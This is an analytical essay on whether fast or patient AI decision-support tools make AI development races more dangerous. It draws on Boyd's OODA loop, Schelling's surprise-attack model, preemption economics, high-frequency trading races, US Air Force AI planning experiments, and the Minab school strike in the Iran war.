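# Fast Decisions or Patient Deliberation: How AI Sensemaking Tools Affect AI Races

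## What do fast tools and patient tools do?

Sensemaking is the work of finding out what is happening, what it means and what may follow from it. One person can do it, as a doctor does when interpreting symptoms. Groups are usually slower because their members have to reach a shared understanding before they can act together. Companies and governments now give parts of this work to AI tools, which summarize incoming reports, estimate how likely various outcomes are and propose responses.

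Some of the same companies and governments compete to build advanced AI. In an AI race, developers or states gain by reaching a capability first, which tempts them to cut safety work. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or slowing of AI training or release, by one developer or several together. How a race goes and whether a pause holds depend partly on what the participants believe about each other, such as whether a rival that promised to stop has done so. Tools that change how people form those beliefs could therefore change the race.

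A fast tool's main benefit is to shorten the time between noticing something and acting on it. A patient tool's main benefit comes from longer or deeper reflection before anyone acts. Patient tools typically produce long-horizon forecasts, which give probabilities for events years away, and pre-mortems, in which a team supposes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The distinction depends on the source of the benefit and has little to do with how long the tool takes to run. A language model can write a pre-mortem in seconds, but the pre-mortem is useful only after someone spends hours examining and challenging it.

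### Boyd's loop, and how far it stretches

The usual case for fast tools borrows from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who taught fighter tactics, helped to design the F-16 and spent much of his retirement on a long set of briefings about conflict. He described a contest as a meeting of cycles in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, hence "OODA loop". The volume that collects the briefings, Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), has an appendix by its editor, Grant Hammond, that explains the cycle step by step. For a pilot in a dogfight it runs roughly like this:

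1. **Observe.** The pilot takes in the surroundings and his own place in them, looking for threats and openings.
2. **Orient.** He fits what he sees to what he brings with him: training, earlier fights, the habits of his service and culture. Out of this comes a menu of possible responses.
3. **Decide.** He picks one response, perhaps the quickest or the least harmful. Boyd treated the choice as a hypothesis.
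4. **Act.** The manoeuvre tests the hypothesis, and its result gives the pilot something new to observe.

When a pilot gets through the cycle faster than his opponent, the opponent reacts to a position the pilot has already left. The opponent's picture of the fight gets worse with each round, and he starts to overreact to some things and miss others. Boyd thought this mechanism explained much more than air combat, and his examples ranged from American F-86s against MiG-15s over Korea to the German defeat of France in 1940. He described the aim in relative terms, as compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's. *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, by retired Marine officers Greenwood and Hoffman, also stresses that Boyd cared about relative tempo, which a side can improve by being hard to read as well as by moving faster.

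Boyd's idea differs somewhat from the popular version, in which the quicker side simply wins. According to Hammond, Boyd never drew the circle of four arrows that usually illustrates it. His final sketch, from 1995, has feedback throughout, and in his briefings he called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Boyd also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony (efforts that fit together) lead to confusion and eventually chaos. Hammond interprets "rapidity" as including knowing when to slow down.

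*Speed versus Quickness*, a Slightly East of New blog post on Boyd's work, illustrates the role of orientation with an example in which side B has the inherently faster loop, but only side A can follow how its opponent understands the situation. A therefore controls the pace and shape of events, and on the post's reading of Boyd, A has the quicker loop. B's speed might still win back the initiative if A fails to press its advantage. The example is artificial and makes A better oriented by definition, so it clarifies the concept but doesn't show how often real contests go that way. *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (Luft, 2023) argues from history that many fights would have ended differently if the fastest combatant always prevailed. This argument still allows that the fastest combatant usually prevails.

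Boyd had doubts about buying speed, too. He complained that after the evacuation of Saigon and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the institutional response was to add more sensors, computers and communications, all tied into one giant system. He wanted people who had faced a variety of situations together and could therefore coordinate with few words. His complaint could also apply to people buying AI tools today.

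It is disputed whether the OODA loop, a model developed from air combat, applies to strategy. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, points out that the fighter pilot had few inputs, a fairly constrained environment and one opponent in similar circumstances. An organisation contains many people running interdependent loops at different paces, and pressure to act quickly can magnify errors made at the observing stage. Daniels adds that a side can move through its own loop so fast that it loses touch with the adversary's, and would do better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports harsher critics, including Hasik and Storr, who see little use for the loop in managing nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies. Other critics note that it falls short of social-science standards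 such as falsifiability and empirical support.

Johnson, following the Boyd scholar Frans Osinga, replies that Boyd meant the loop as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, never as a tested model. That seems a fair defence of Boyd, but an analogy can only suggest that speed wins, so anyone using him to argue for fast tools needs evidence from elsewhere.

Greenwood and Hoffman admire Boyd but rebuild his loop for strategic work. In their account, strategy depends less on fast decisions than on finding and deeply understanding the right problem, which a group does through discussion, whereas Boyd's pilot thought alone. They replace the "orient" step, where they place sensemaking, with a longer "design" step in which staff frame the problem, generate several approaches, test them and revise them. The leadership of an AI company or a ministry looks much more like that staff than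 like the pilot.

### One report, two tools

Suppose an AI developer hears that a rival's newest model can run long research projects by itself and will be released in a few months. The claim comes from a former employee of the rival, and nobody else has confirmed it.

A fast tool takes the claim, the rival's publications and the developer's own plans, and within minutes returns a one-page summary with three ranked options: bring the next release forward, keep to the schedule, or seek confirmation first. It recommends bringing the release forward. The leadership can meet by noon with the same page in front of everyone, which helps a lot if the claim is true and time is short. But the ranking already depends on a judgement about what the developer should care about, such as how bad it would be to come second. Johnson worries about this blurring of a machine's prediction with the judgement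 that people were supposed to make.

A patient tool given the same report might put the chance that the claim is accurate at 40%, and the chance that the rival still holds a clear lead in three years at 15% (both figures are illustrative). It then runs a pre-mortem, which supposes that the developer brought its release forward and that a year later the result was a disaster. Possible causes are that the former employee was wrong, the shortened testing missed a fault, or the rival saw the developer hurry and hurried as well. Finally, the tool lists what would change its conclusion, such as a second independent source or signs that the rival has bought far more computing power. The leadership gets reasons to find out specific things before committing themselves, but no recommendation for what to do by noon.

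Fast and patient tools can both fail in the same situation. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the two failures in a military setting. A decision based on a single snapshot may be out of date by the time anyone carries it out, because the situation has changed. A deliberately slow process may still be running when the chance to act has gone. The argument is conceptual, but it applies easily to AI races. If the rival releases its model in six weeks, an eight-week review of how to respond will finish too late to be useful, however good it is.

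### Which steps get faster

A decision can be split into five steps: noticing, interpreting, checking, choosing and acting. Four of these closely match the steps in Boyd's loop, which has no separate step for checking because the action itself is the test. That suits a pilot, who sees within seconds whether a turn was a mistake and may be able to correct it. A developer that releases a model or skips a round of safety tests may learn that this was a mistake only months later, when it can't be undone. The developer therefore has to check decisions of this kind before acting on them.

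AI speeds up the five steps very unevenly. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) describes military systems that fuse data and recognise patterns in real time, which helps with noticing and interpreting, while automation takes over more of the choosing and acting. Raska warns that faster interpretation may produce a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability each reinterpret the same event. Similarly, a developer who uses three tools to summarise one rumour could end up with three different versions of it.

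*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a framework for researchers who work with AI, observes that a model can produce an analysis in moments, but checking whether it is reliable may require reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. The length of the output doesn't reliably predict how much work this takes, since a brief answer can hide an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. Better models can help with the checking, but they may also produce more material to check.

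Two small studies of actual use point the same way. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) describes a graduate software-engineering course in which groups of students used AI to review research literature. The groups produced first drafts sooner, but spent part of the time saved reformatting outputs, adjusting prompts, resolving inconsistencies and validating results. Some groups asked the AI for one stage of the review, accepted its answer and moved on to the next, with little revision of earlier decisions. In a multinational pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), people generally did their own checks before and after consulting the AI, but these checks sometimes seemed inadequate for the task, particularly under time pressure. One course and one pilot can't show how common this is, but they suggest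 that hurried users check less even when nobody has told them to.

An organisation could also automate the checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) contrasts two futures. In one, people deliberately let human judgement limit the pace. In the other, AI systems check each other's work and people review only the uncertain or high-stakes cases. Automated checking removes the human bottleneck, but if the checking systems miss the same errors as the system that wrote the analysis, it also removes the protection that human review provided.

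### Thirty days, less ten

In this invented example, a developer without a tool takes 30 days to respond to the report. A fast tool shortens only the time spent interpreting the report and choosing a response.

| Step | What happens | Days without the tool | Days with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The report reaches someone who sees that it matters | 2 | 2 |
| Interpreting | Analysts work out what the rival's model could do | 8 | 1 |
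| Checking | Staff look for a second source and test the claim | 12 | 12 |
| Choosing | The leadership compares options | 5 | 2 |
| Acting | Teams carry out the decision | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 30 | 20 |

Interpreting is now eight times faster, but the whole process is only a third shorter. Checking has gone from 40% of the total time to 60%, so anyone in a hurry will try to shorten it next. Checking takes 12 days, so the total could not fall below that even if a tool made the other four steps instantaneous. If the tool's analysis contains enough new claims to need four more days of checking, the tool saves six days instead of ten.

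If the ten days are real, though, the developer can now act on day 20. It can also still act on day 30 and spend the ten days on further review, which raises the time for checking from 12 days to 22, or it can act on any day in between. The choice depends on what the developer gains or loses by waiting, not on the software.

Suppose the first extra day of review has a 3% chance of catching a mistake that would cost $100 million, which makes that day worth $3 million, and the value of each further day falls steadily to $750,000 by the tenth. If the board meets on day 30 and the developer gains nothing by being ready sooner, it should spend all ten days on review. If each day of delay instead loses the developer an expected $5 million to its rival, no extra day is worthwhile and it should act on day 20. How the cost of delay builds up over time matters here as much as its size. When the deadline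 is fixed, the developer can spend time a tool saves elsewhere on more review. But when each day of delay costs the same amount, the tool doesn't change how much review is worth doing, so all the time saved should go into acting sooner.

In a race, much of the loss from waiting comes from first-mover advantage, the extra gain from acting before a rival does. The loss also depends on how fast the rival moves, and the rival can buy the same tool. These points can support opposite conclusions.

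One hypothesis is that speed rewards the first developer to act. Both developers know that either can now move on day 20, so neither wants to spend day 21 on review while the other ships. They would use the ten days saved to ship sooner rather than to review. A pause would also be harder to keep, because a short lapse by one side could do more harm to the other.

The opposite hypothesis is that speed lets everyone notice and respond before harm is done. This depends on the reaction lag, which is the time between one party's move and another's response, including the time needed to detect the move. Suppose a rival needs 25 days to turn a head start into a lead it can keep. If the reaction lag is 30 days, a developer that waits for proof will respond too late, so it has reason to act on a rumour. If the lag is 20 days, the developer can wait for proof and still respond in time, and a rival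 has much less to gain from breaking a pause.

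## When does acting first pay?

Strategists and economists call it preemption when one side acts earlier than it otherwise would to forestall a rival. The theory developed around two different problems, surprise attack in a nuclear standoff and the adoption of new technology by competing firms. In both, sides that would rather wait may act early because of what they expect their rival to do.

### Striking out of fear

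Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational enemies could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

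Schelling built a model to see whether this kind of fear reinforces itself. Two sides each choose whether to attack. Each gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. In his main example *h* is 0.5, so even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace and neither side has a reason to attack first. He then adds a probability *P* that a side attacks anyway, through irrationality, a misjudged payoff or an accident, and assumes both sides know it.

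Attacking is now worth (1 − *P*)*h* on average, because the surprise works only if the other side was holding back. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, because the side that waits enjoys peace if the other holds back and suffers a surprise attack if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*

When there is more to gain from surprise, it takes less suspicion to start a war. With *h* at 0.5, a side should wait unless it puts the chance of an unprovoked attack above 50%. With *h* at 0.9, a chance of just over 10% would be enough to justify striking first.

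Schelling wanted to know whether the two sides' fears would multiply, each adding to the other. The fears don't multiply among players who calculate. If both probabilities are below the threshold, both sides wait. If either is above it, both attack, since the worried side will strike first and the other side knows this. When *P* is 0.8 for both sides, both attack, even though each would get 0.04 if both waited and gets 0 when both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does.

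In a model with warning systems, fear can build up gradually. A warning system may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will usually demand less evidence before it retaliates. That makes a false alarm more likely, so the other side has more to fear and tends to lower its own standard of evidence. Each adjustment is sensible by itself, but the two sides end up with a higher risk of accidental war than they would have chosen together. Schelling found that if the sides were equally likely to attack deliberately, could only have identical systems, and preferred peace even to victory, both would do best with no warning system. He also cautioned that some technical improvements in warning could lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

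An AI tool that monitors a rival developer is a warning system in this sense. If a developer reacts to a worrying report by asking for less proof next time, a faster stream of reports could make both developers more easily alarmed, even if the reports are no less accurate.

Schelling's remedies mostly reduce the gain from surprise. A side may benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the other, or even from paying for the other's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

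### Adopting too early

For firms, the downside of hurrying is usually that they get a worse or more expensive version of something they would have bought anyway. Reinganum described the basic trade-off in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). A firm that adopts a cost-reducing technology before its rival can make large profits at the rival's expense, but adopting it may cost less if the firm takes longer to do so.

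Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied how the threat of preemption affects this trade-off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new machine gets cheaper every year. A firm that was sure of buying first would wait until year 5 and gain 60. Buying first would gain it 54 in year 4, 44 in year 3 and 30 in year 2. The firm that buys second gains 30 in any case. If firm A plans to buy in year 5, firm B will buy in year 4, since 54 is better than 30. A would then rather buy in year 3, and B can respond by buying in year 2. The process stops there, because buying first gains no more than buying second.

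Fudenberg and Tirole show that when two firms compete to be first, the competition uses up the whole advantage of being first. They call this rent equalization, and it doesn't generally hold for larger groups. They also found an exception that matters for AI races. If the gain from preemption is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, and this is the best outcome they could reach by behaving alike. A rush therefore starts only if the prize for going first is big enough to make each firm doubt that the other will wait.

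### What waiting is worth

When an action can't be undone and information is still arriving, acting now gives up the chance to use that information. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value", and it depends on whether the information could change the decision. A developer may gain a lot by waiting for test results if a bad result would make it cancel the release, but it gains nothing if it would release the model anyway.

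The option value of waiting can outweigh the incentive to move before a rival. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that invest in a growing market with uncertain demand. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest at the same time, on the date that is best for society. Under other conditions the timing is worse for society, so uncertainty encourages patience but doesn't guarantee it.

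To compare the two forces, suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A successful release is worth 100 if the developer is in first place and 40 if it is in second. These numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. A release without a check fails 30% of the time, and a failure costs the developer 100. A check finds every failure in time to cancel the release at no cost, but it takes 20 days.

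| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Release first without checking | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 | 40 |
| Check, then release first | 0.7 × 100 | 70 |
| Check, then release second | 0.7 × 40 | 28 |

If the rival needs 30 days, the developer can check and still come first, so checking is worth 70, compared with 40 for an immediate release. If a fast tool cuts the rival's time to 5 days, a developer that checks will come second and get 28, so it does better to release at once for 40. Skipping the check becomes rational only because the rival is faster, since the model is as likely to fail as before and the check is just as good at finding failures.

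This can reverse again if second place is valuable enough. If second place is worth *S*, checking and coming second is worth 0.7*S*, which exceeds 40 once *S* is more than about 57. A developer that expects to do reasonably well from second place can therefore do better by being patient, even against a much faster rival.

The check saves an average of 30 because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 100. Coming second instead of first lowers the average payoff by 42, because there is a 70% chance of losing the 60 that separates the two places. In general, then, skipping the check is better only if it raises the chance of coming first by more than 30/42, or about 71 percentage points. Against the 5-day rival, skipping it raises that chance from 0 to 100%.

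Hurrying helps much less against an equally fast rival. Suppose each developer can either check or hurry, and each has an even chance of coming first when they make the same choice. Hurrying raises a developer's chance of coming first by 50 points, whatever the rival does. If a failure would set the developer back 100, that gain is too small to justify skipping the check, so both should check. But if a failure would set the developer back only 60, the check is worth only 18, and hurrying is better for any gain above about 43 points. Both developers then hurry and average 31 each, when they would have averaged 49 by checking. This is Schelling's prisoner's dilemma again. It could also arise when a failure does 100 of damage but the developer bears only 60 of it and the public bears the rest. Formal models of safety-cutting in AI races cover this problem.

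The example leaves out several things, including the rival's own risk of failure, which could change the answer. A rival that releases in 5 days may have skipped its check, in which case it also has a 30% chance of failing. If its failure leaves first place open, a successful release is worth an expected 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 to the patient developer, just above the break-even value of 57. Waiting would then be slightly better, even against the fast rival. Acting first would be better if the rival's failure damaged the whole market, for example by making customers distrust every developer's models.

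Real checks also miss some failures, and a developer can often run part of a check, which might find most of the serious problems in the first few days. Finally, the two developers in the example interact only once, while real developers can reward or punish each other's conduct over many releases.

### A speed race in microseconds

Stock exchanges are an unusually well-measured case of firms paying to be first. A firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell a share has to update them when news arrives. Until it does, faster firms can trade against its stale prices at a profit. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. For example, if the price of a futures contract on a US share index jumps in Chicago, firms race to trade against stale prices in everything that normally moves with the index.

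Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the design of exchanges. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, as they arrive. Even if ten firms see the same news at the same instant and respond with identical equipment, one firm's order will be first and that firm will collect the profit. Firms therefore have a reason to pay for slightly faster equipment, even when none of them knows anything the others don't. Budish and his colleagues estimated that one type of trade, between S&P 500 futures and funds that track the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

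It was hard to go from one trade to the whole market because ordinary exchange data record completed trades but not the attempts that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using the messages that traders and the exchange send each other, which include the failed attempts. The UK's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to supply the messages, about 2.2 billion in all, for the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. A single clock recorded when each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, which is in effect the finishing line.

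In the 2021 working-paper version, the researchers counted an event as a race if at least two participants tried to take or cancel orders for the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon for its sender to have been reacting to the first. The time allowed between the two messages was typically about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

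Shares in the hundred largest companies each averaged 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of an average trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races and also made most of the losing attempts.

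The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly one in five had lost money a second later. The estimated total is about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. It also rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange more than a decade ago, so it is not a current measurement.

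The cost is noticeable for large investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%, though they think ordinary households needn't worry about it when saving for retirement. The races are an extreme case of the 100/40 example. Coming second is worth nothing, a mistake costs very little, and 10 microseconds is too short for any useful check, so the firms have a strong reason to spend on speed.

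### Taking away the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. Each auction would work like this:

1. **Collect.** For a tenth of a second, traders send, change and cancel orders. The exchange gathers the messages without acting on them.
2. **Combine.** When the interval ends, the exchange treats all remaining orders as if they had arrived together, and adds up how much people want to buy and sell at each price.
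3. **Trade.** The exchange finds the price at which supply meets demand, and every trade in the batch happens at that price.
4. **Publish.** Traders see the result, and the next interval begins.

Suppose a firm is offering a share at 100 when public news raises the share's value to 101. Under continuous trading, the firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy. One of the rivals gets there first 90% of the time, so the firm has to charge investors more to cover its losses. In a batch auction, the firm only has to cancel before the interval ends. If it is late and several rivals want the share, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards 101.

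The auction removes most of the value of speed without slowing the firms down. Speed still helps when news arrives just before the end of an interval, but a firm with a 10-microsecond advantage can use it only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of a tenth-of-a-second interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, agree that batch auctions are better when all news is public, but find that they can be worse when some traders have private information. Suppose a seller offers two shares, and each order to buy is a sign that the shares are worth 1 more. One or two orders will arrive, with equal probability. If the seller asks 1 for the first share and 2 for the second, it breaks even. If it asks 1.5 for the first share, it gains 0.5 when one order arrives and loses nothing when two arrive, because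 both shares then sell at 2. In their model, competition doesn't remove this markup. When trading is heavy and private information is common, the markups can cost investors more than sniping does. To fix this, Eibelshäuser and Smetak suggest letting traders make their orders conditional on how many buyers turn up.

They also survey other criticisms, including that traders dislike not knowing whether an order will go through. Still, two of the critical studies they cite put the best interval at around half a second, longer than the tenth of a second Budish and colleagues used as their example.

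The evidence from real exchanges is thin. Periodic auctions handled only about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019. One likely reason is that exchanges make money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space next to their own computers. In the largest natural experiment, the Taiwan Stock Exchange went the other way, moving from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. According to Eibelshäuser and Smetak, a study by Riccò and Wang found that batch auctions had smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, but also lower trading volume. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by Citadel Securities, a trading firm with a stake in the answer, instead reports smaller gaps and more than twice as many shares on offer after the change. A sell-off in the same month also makes the effect of the change hard to isolate. It wiped out US$340 billion of market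 value in two weeks, according to Taipei Times (2020).

A more basic difficulty with copying the idea for AI releases is that developers can release their models without going through any institution comparable to an exchange. An exchange can ignore a lead of a few microseconds because traders have to go through it.

### When faster tools reward haste

The most obvious reason to act first is that first place is worth much more than second. How much more depends partly on whether a firm that falls behind can catch up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that a tiny head start can be enough to preempt every rival, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. A developer has little reason to skip a check for a two-week lead if it expects rivals to catch up with their next release, but much more reason if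 it expects the lead to become permanent.

Irreversibility can make both checking and speed more valuable. If the developer can't undo its own mistakes, checking is worth more. In the 100/40 example, checking is the better choice even against the 5-day rival once the loss from a failure exceeds 140. But if the developer can't undo or answer what its rival does, waiting becomes more dangerous. Schelling saw this as the central problem of nuclear deterrence. He argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving, because deterrence depends on the force that can still strike back. If both sides' forces could survive a first strike, neither would be much tempted to launch one, and neither would need to react so quickly to what might be a false alarm. Fast tools are most dangerous when a developer can neither answer its rival's first move nor undo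 its own errors, since it then has a strong reason to hurry and a lot to lose by hurrying.

The remaining condition is that checking doesn't speed up along with deciding. If the tool that cut the rival's time to 5 days also cut the developer's check from 20 days to 4, the developer could check, release first and get 70 again. Cutting the check to 10 days wouldn't help, because the rival would still release first.

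## What happens to decisions when AI speeds them up?

In 2025 the US Air Force timed people and AI tools on the same planning problems in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments measured how much faster AI can make one step of a decision. In February 2026 the US opened a war against Iran with AI-assisted targeting, and on the first day its missiles hit a primary school. The war gives some evidence of what happens to the other steps when AI speeds one up.

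### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2, an experiment in the summer of 2025, dealt only with choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools to help them. The final trials compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the unaided crews. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department reported that the software was about as accurate as people.

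Days later, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, gave reporters a less favorable account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He thought two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks.

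The two accounts are compatible because a tool can be as accurate as a crew and still produce many more bad plans. If both get 70% of their plans right, a crew that writes three plans will produce about one bad one, while a tool that generates 6,000 will produce 1,800. The general also described subtle errors, which take more expertise to catch than obvious ones.

The time the tool saves therefore depends on the checking. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write three plans by hand. But the officer needs only one sound plan. If 70% of the plans are sound, an officer who makes no mistakes will find one in about three minutes on average, so the tool still saves most of the time. An officer who catches only half of the flawed plans will accept a flawed one about 18% of the time. If the officer catches nine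 in ten, this falls to 4%.

### What lies behind the 97%

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators faced broader problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports much better results for the machines.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
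| Task | Match a weapon to a known target | Plan a response to a larger problem |
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

The bottom row compares the best of several tools with people in general, which overstates the tools' advantage. Suppose six equally good tools each produced 20 plans, with an 80% chance of getting each plan right. The best of the six would score about 91% on average through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but the figure for a typical tool would be more useful.

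Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had also put all the data into a consistent form and adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand, so the tool's time of under a minute excludes a good deal of human work.

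Henley explains that the simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% may therefore be a poor guide to how often a tool would choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact), but one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

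The Air Force measured all of this itself. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of its research laboratory, collected the DASH-2 data and was a partner in DASH-3. The Air Force's published accounts omit the companies' names, how it decided that a plan was viable, the number of plans it judged, and the scores of the other DASH-3 tools.

Even a perfect tool would have sped up only a small part of the job. Breaking Defense reports that, in the Air Force's framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by only 7%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

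### A thousand targets in a day

In Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, which was already in service. The system, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers can ask it for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. After the attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

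US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, or one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people worked in parallel and had prepared lists beforehand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, and the White House put it at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

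On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ. The Pentagon had still not released its internal report in October 2026, so much of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Satellite images confirm parts of that account.

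The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. In 2013 satellite images, the school and compound were one site, but in 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes 2018 images that showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

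A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

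Commanders had other warnings. Important databases carried notices that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources believed this contributed directly to the attack on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

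Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry described other lapses. Maven had shortened much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the attack. A UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report.

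None of this shows that AI chose the school. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected human error in wartime. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. However, Klare, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir designed it, the officials who complained about over-reliance could be right that staff failed to make checks because they trusted the software.

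### Would a slower campaign have spared the school?

The case fits the idea that speeding up one step exposes the slower ones. Maven could assemble a target list in minutes, but the list was only as current as its database, which people still had to update by hand. An old record does little harm until someone acts on it, and a military that strikes 1,000 targets in a day acts on many records before anyone rechecks them.

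But the slow process had also failed. The analyst's note sat in the wrong system for about seven years, and the military didn't correct the record. Another week of planning wouldn't have helped if staff had spent it reading the same database, though it might have if commanders had acted on the warnings about old intelligence, since recent images would have shown a school. Either correcting the record or heeding the warnings would probably have been enough to prevent the mistake. The first failure was due to bad data, but haste seems to have contributed to the failure to heed the warnings.

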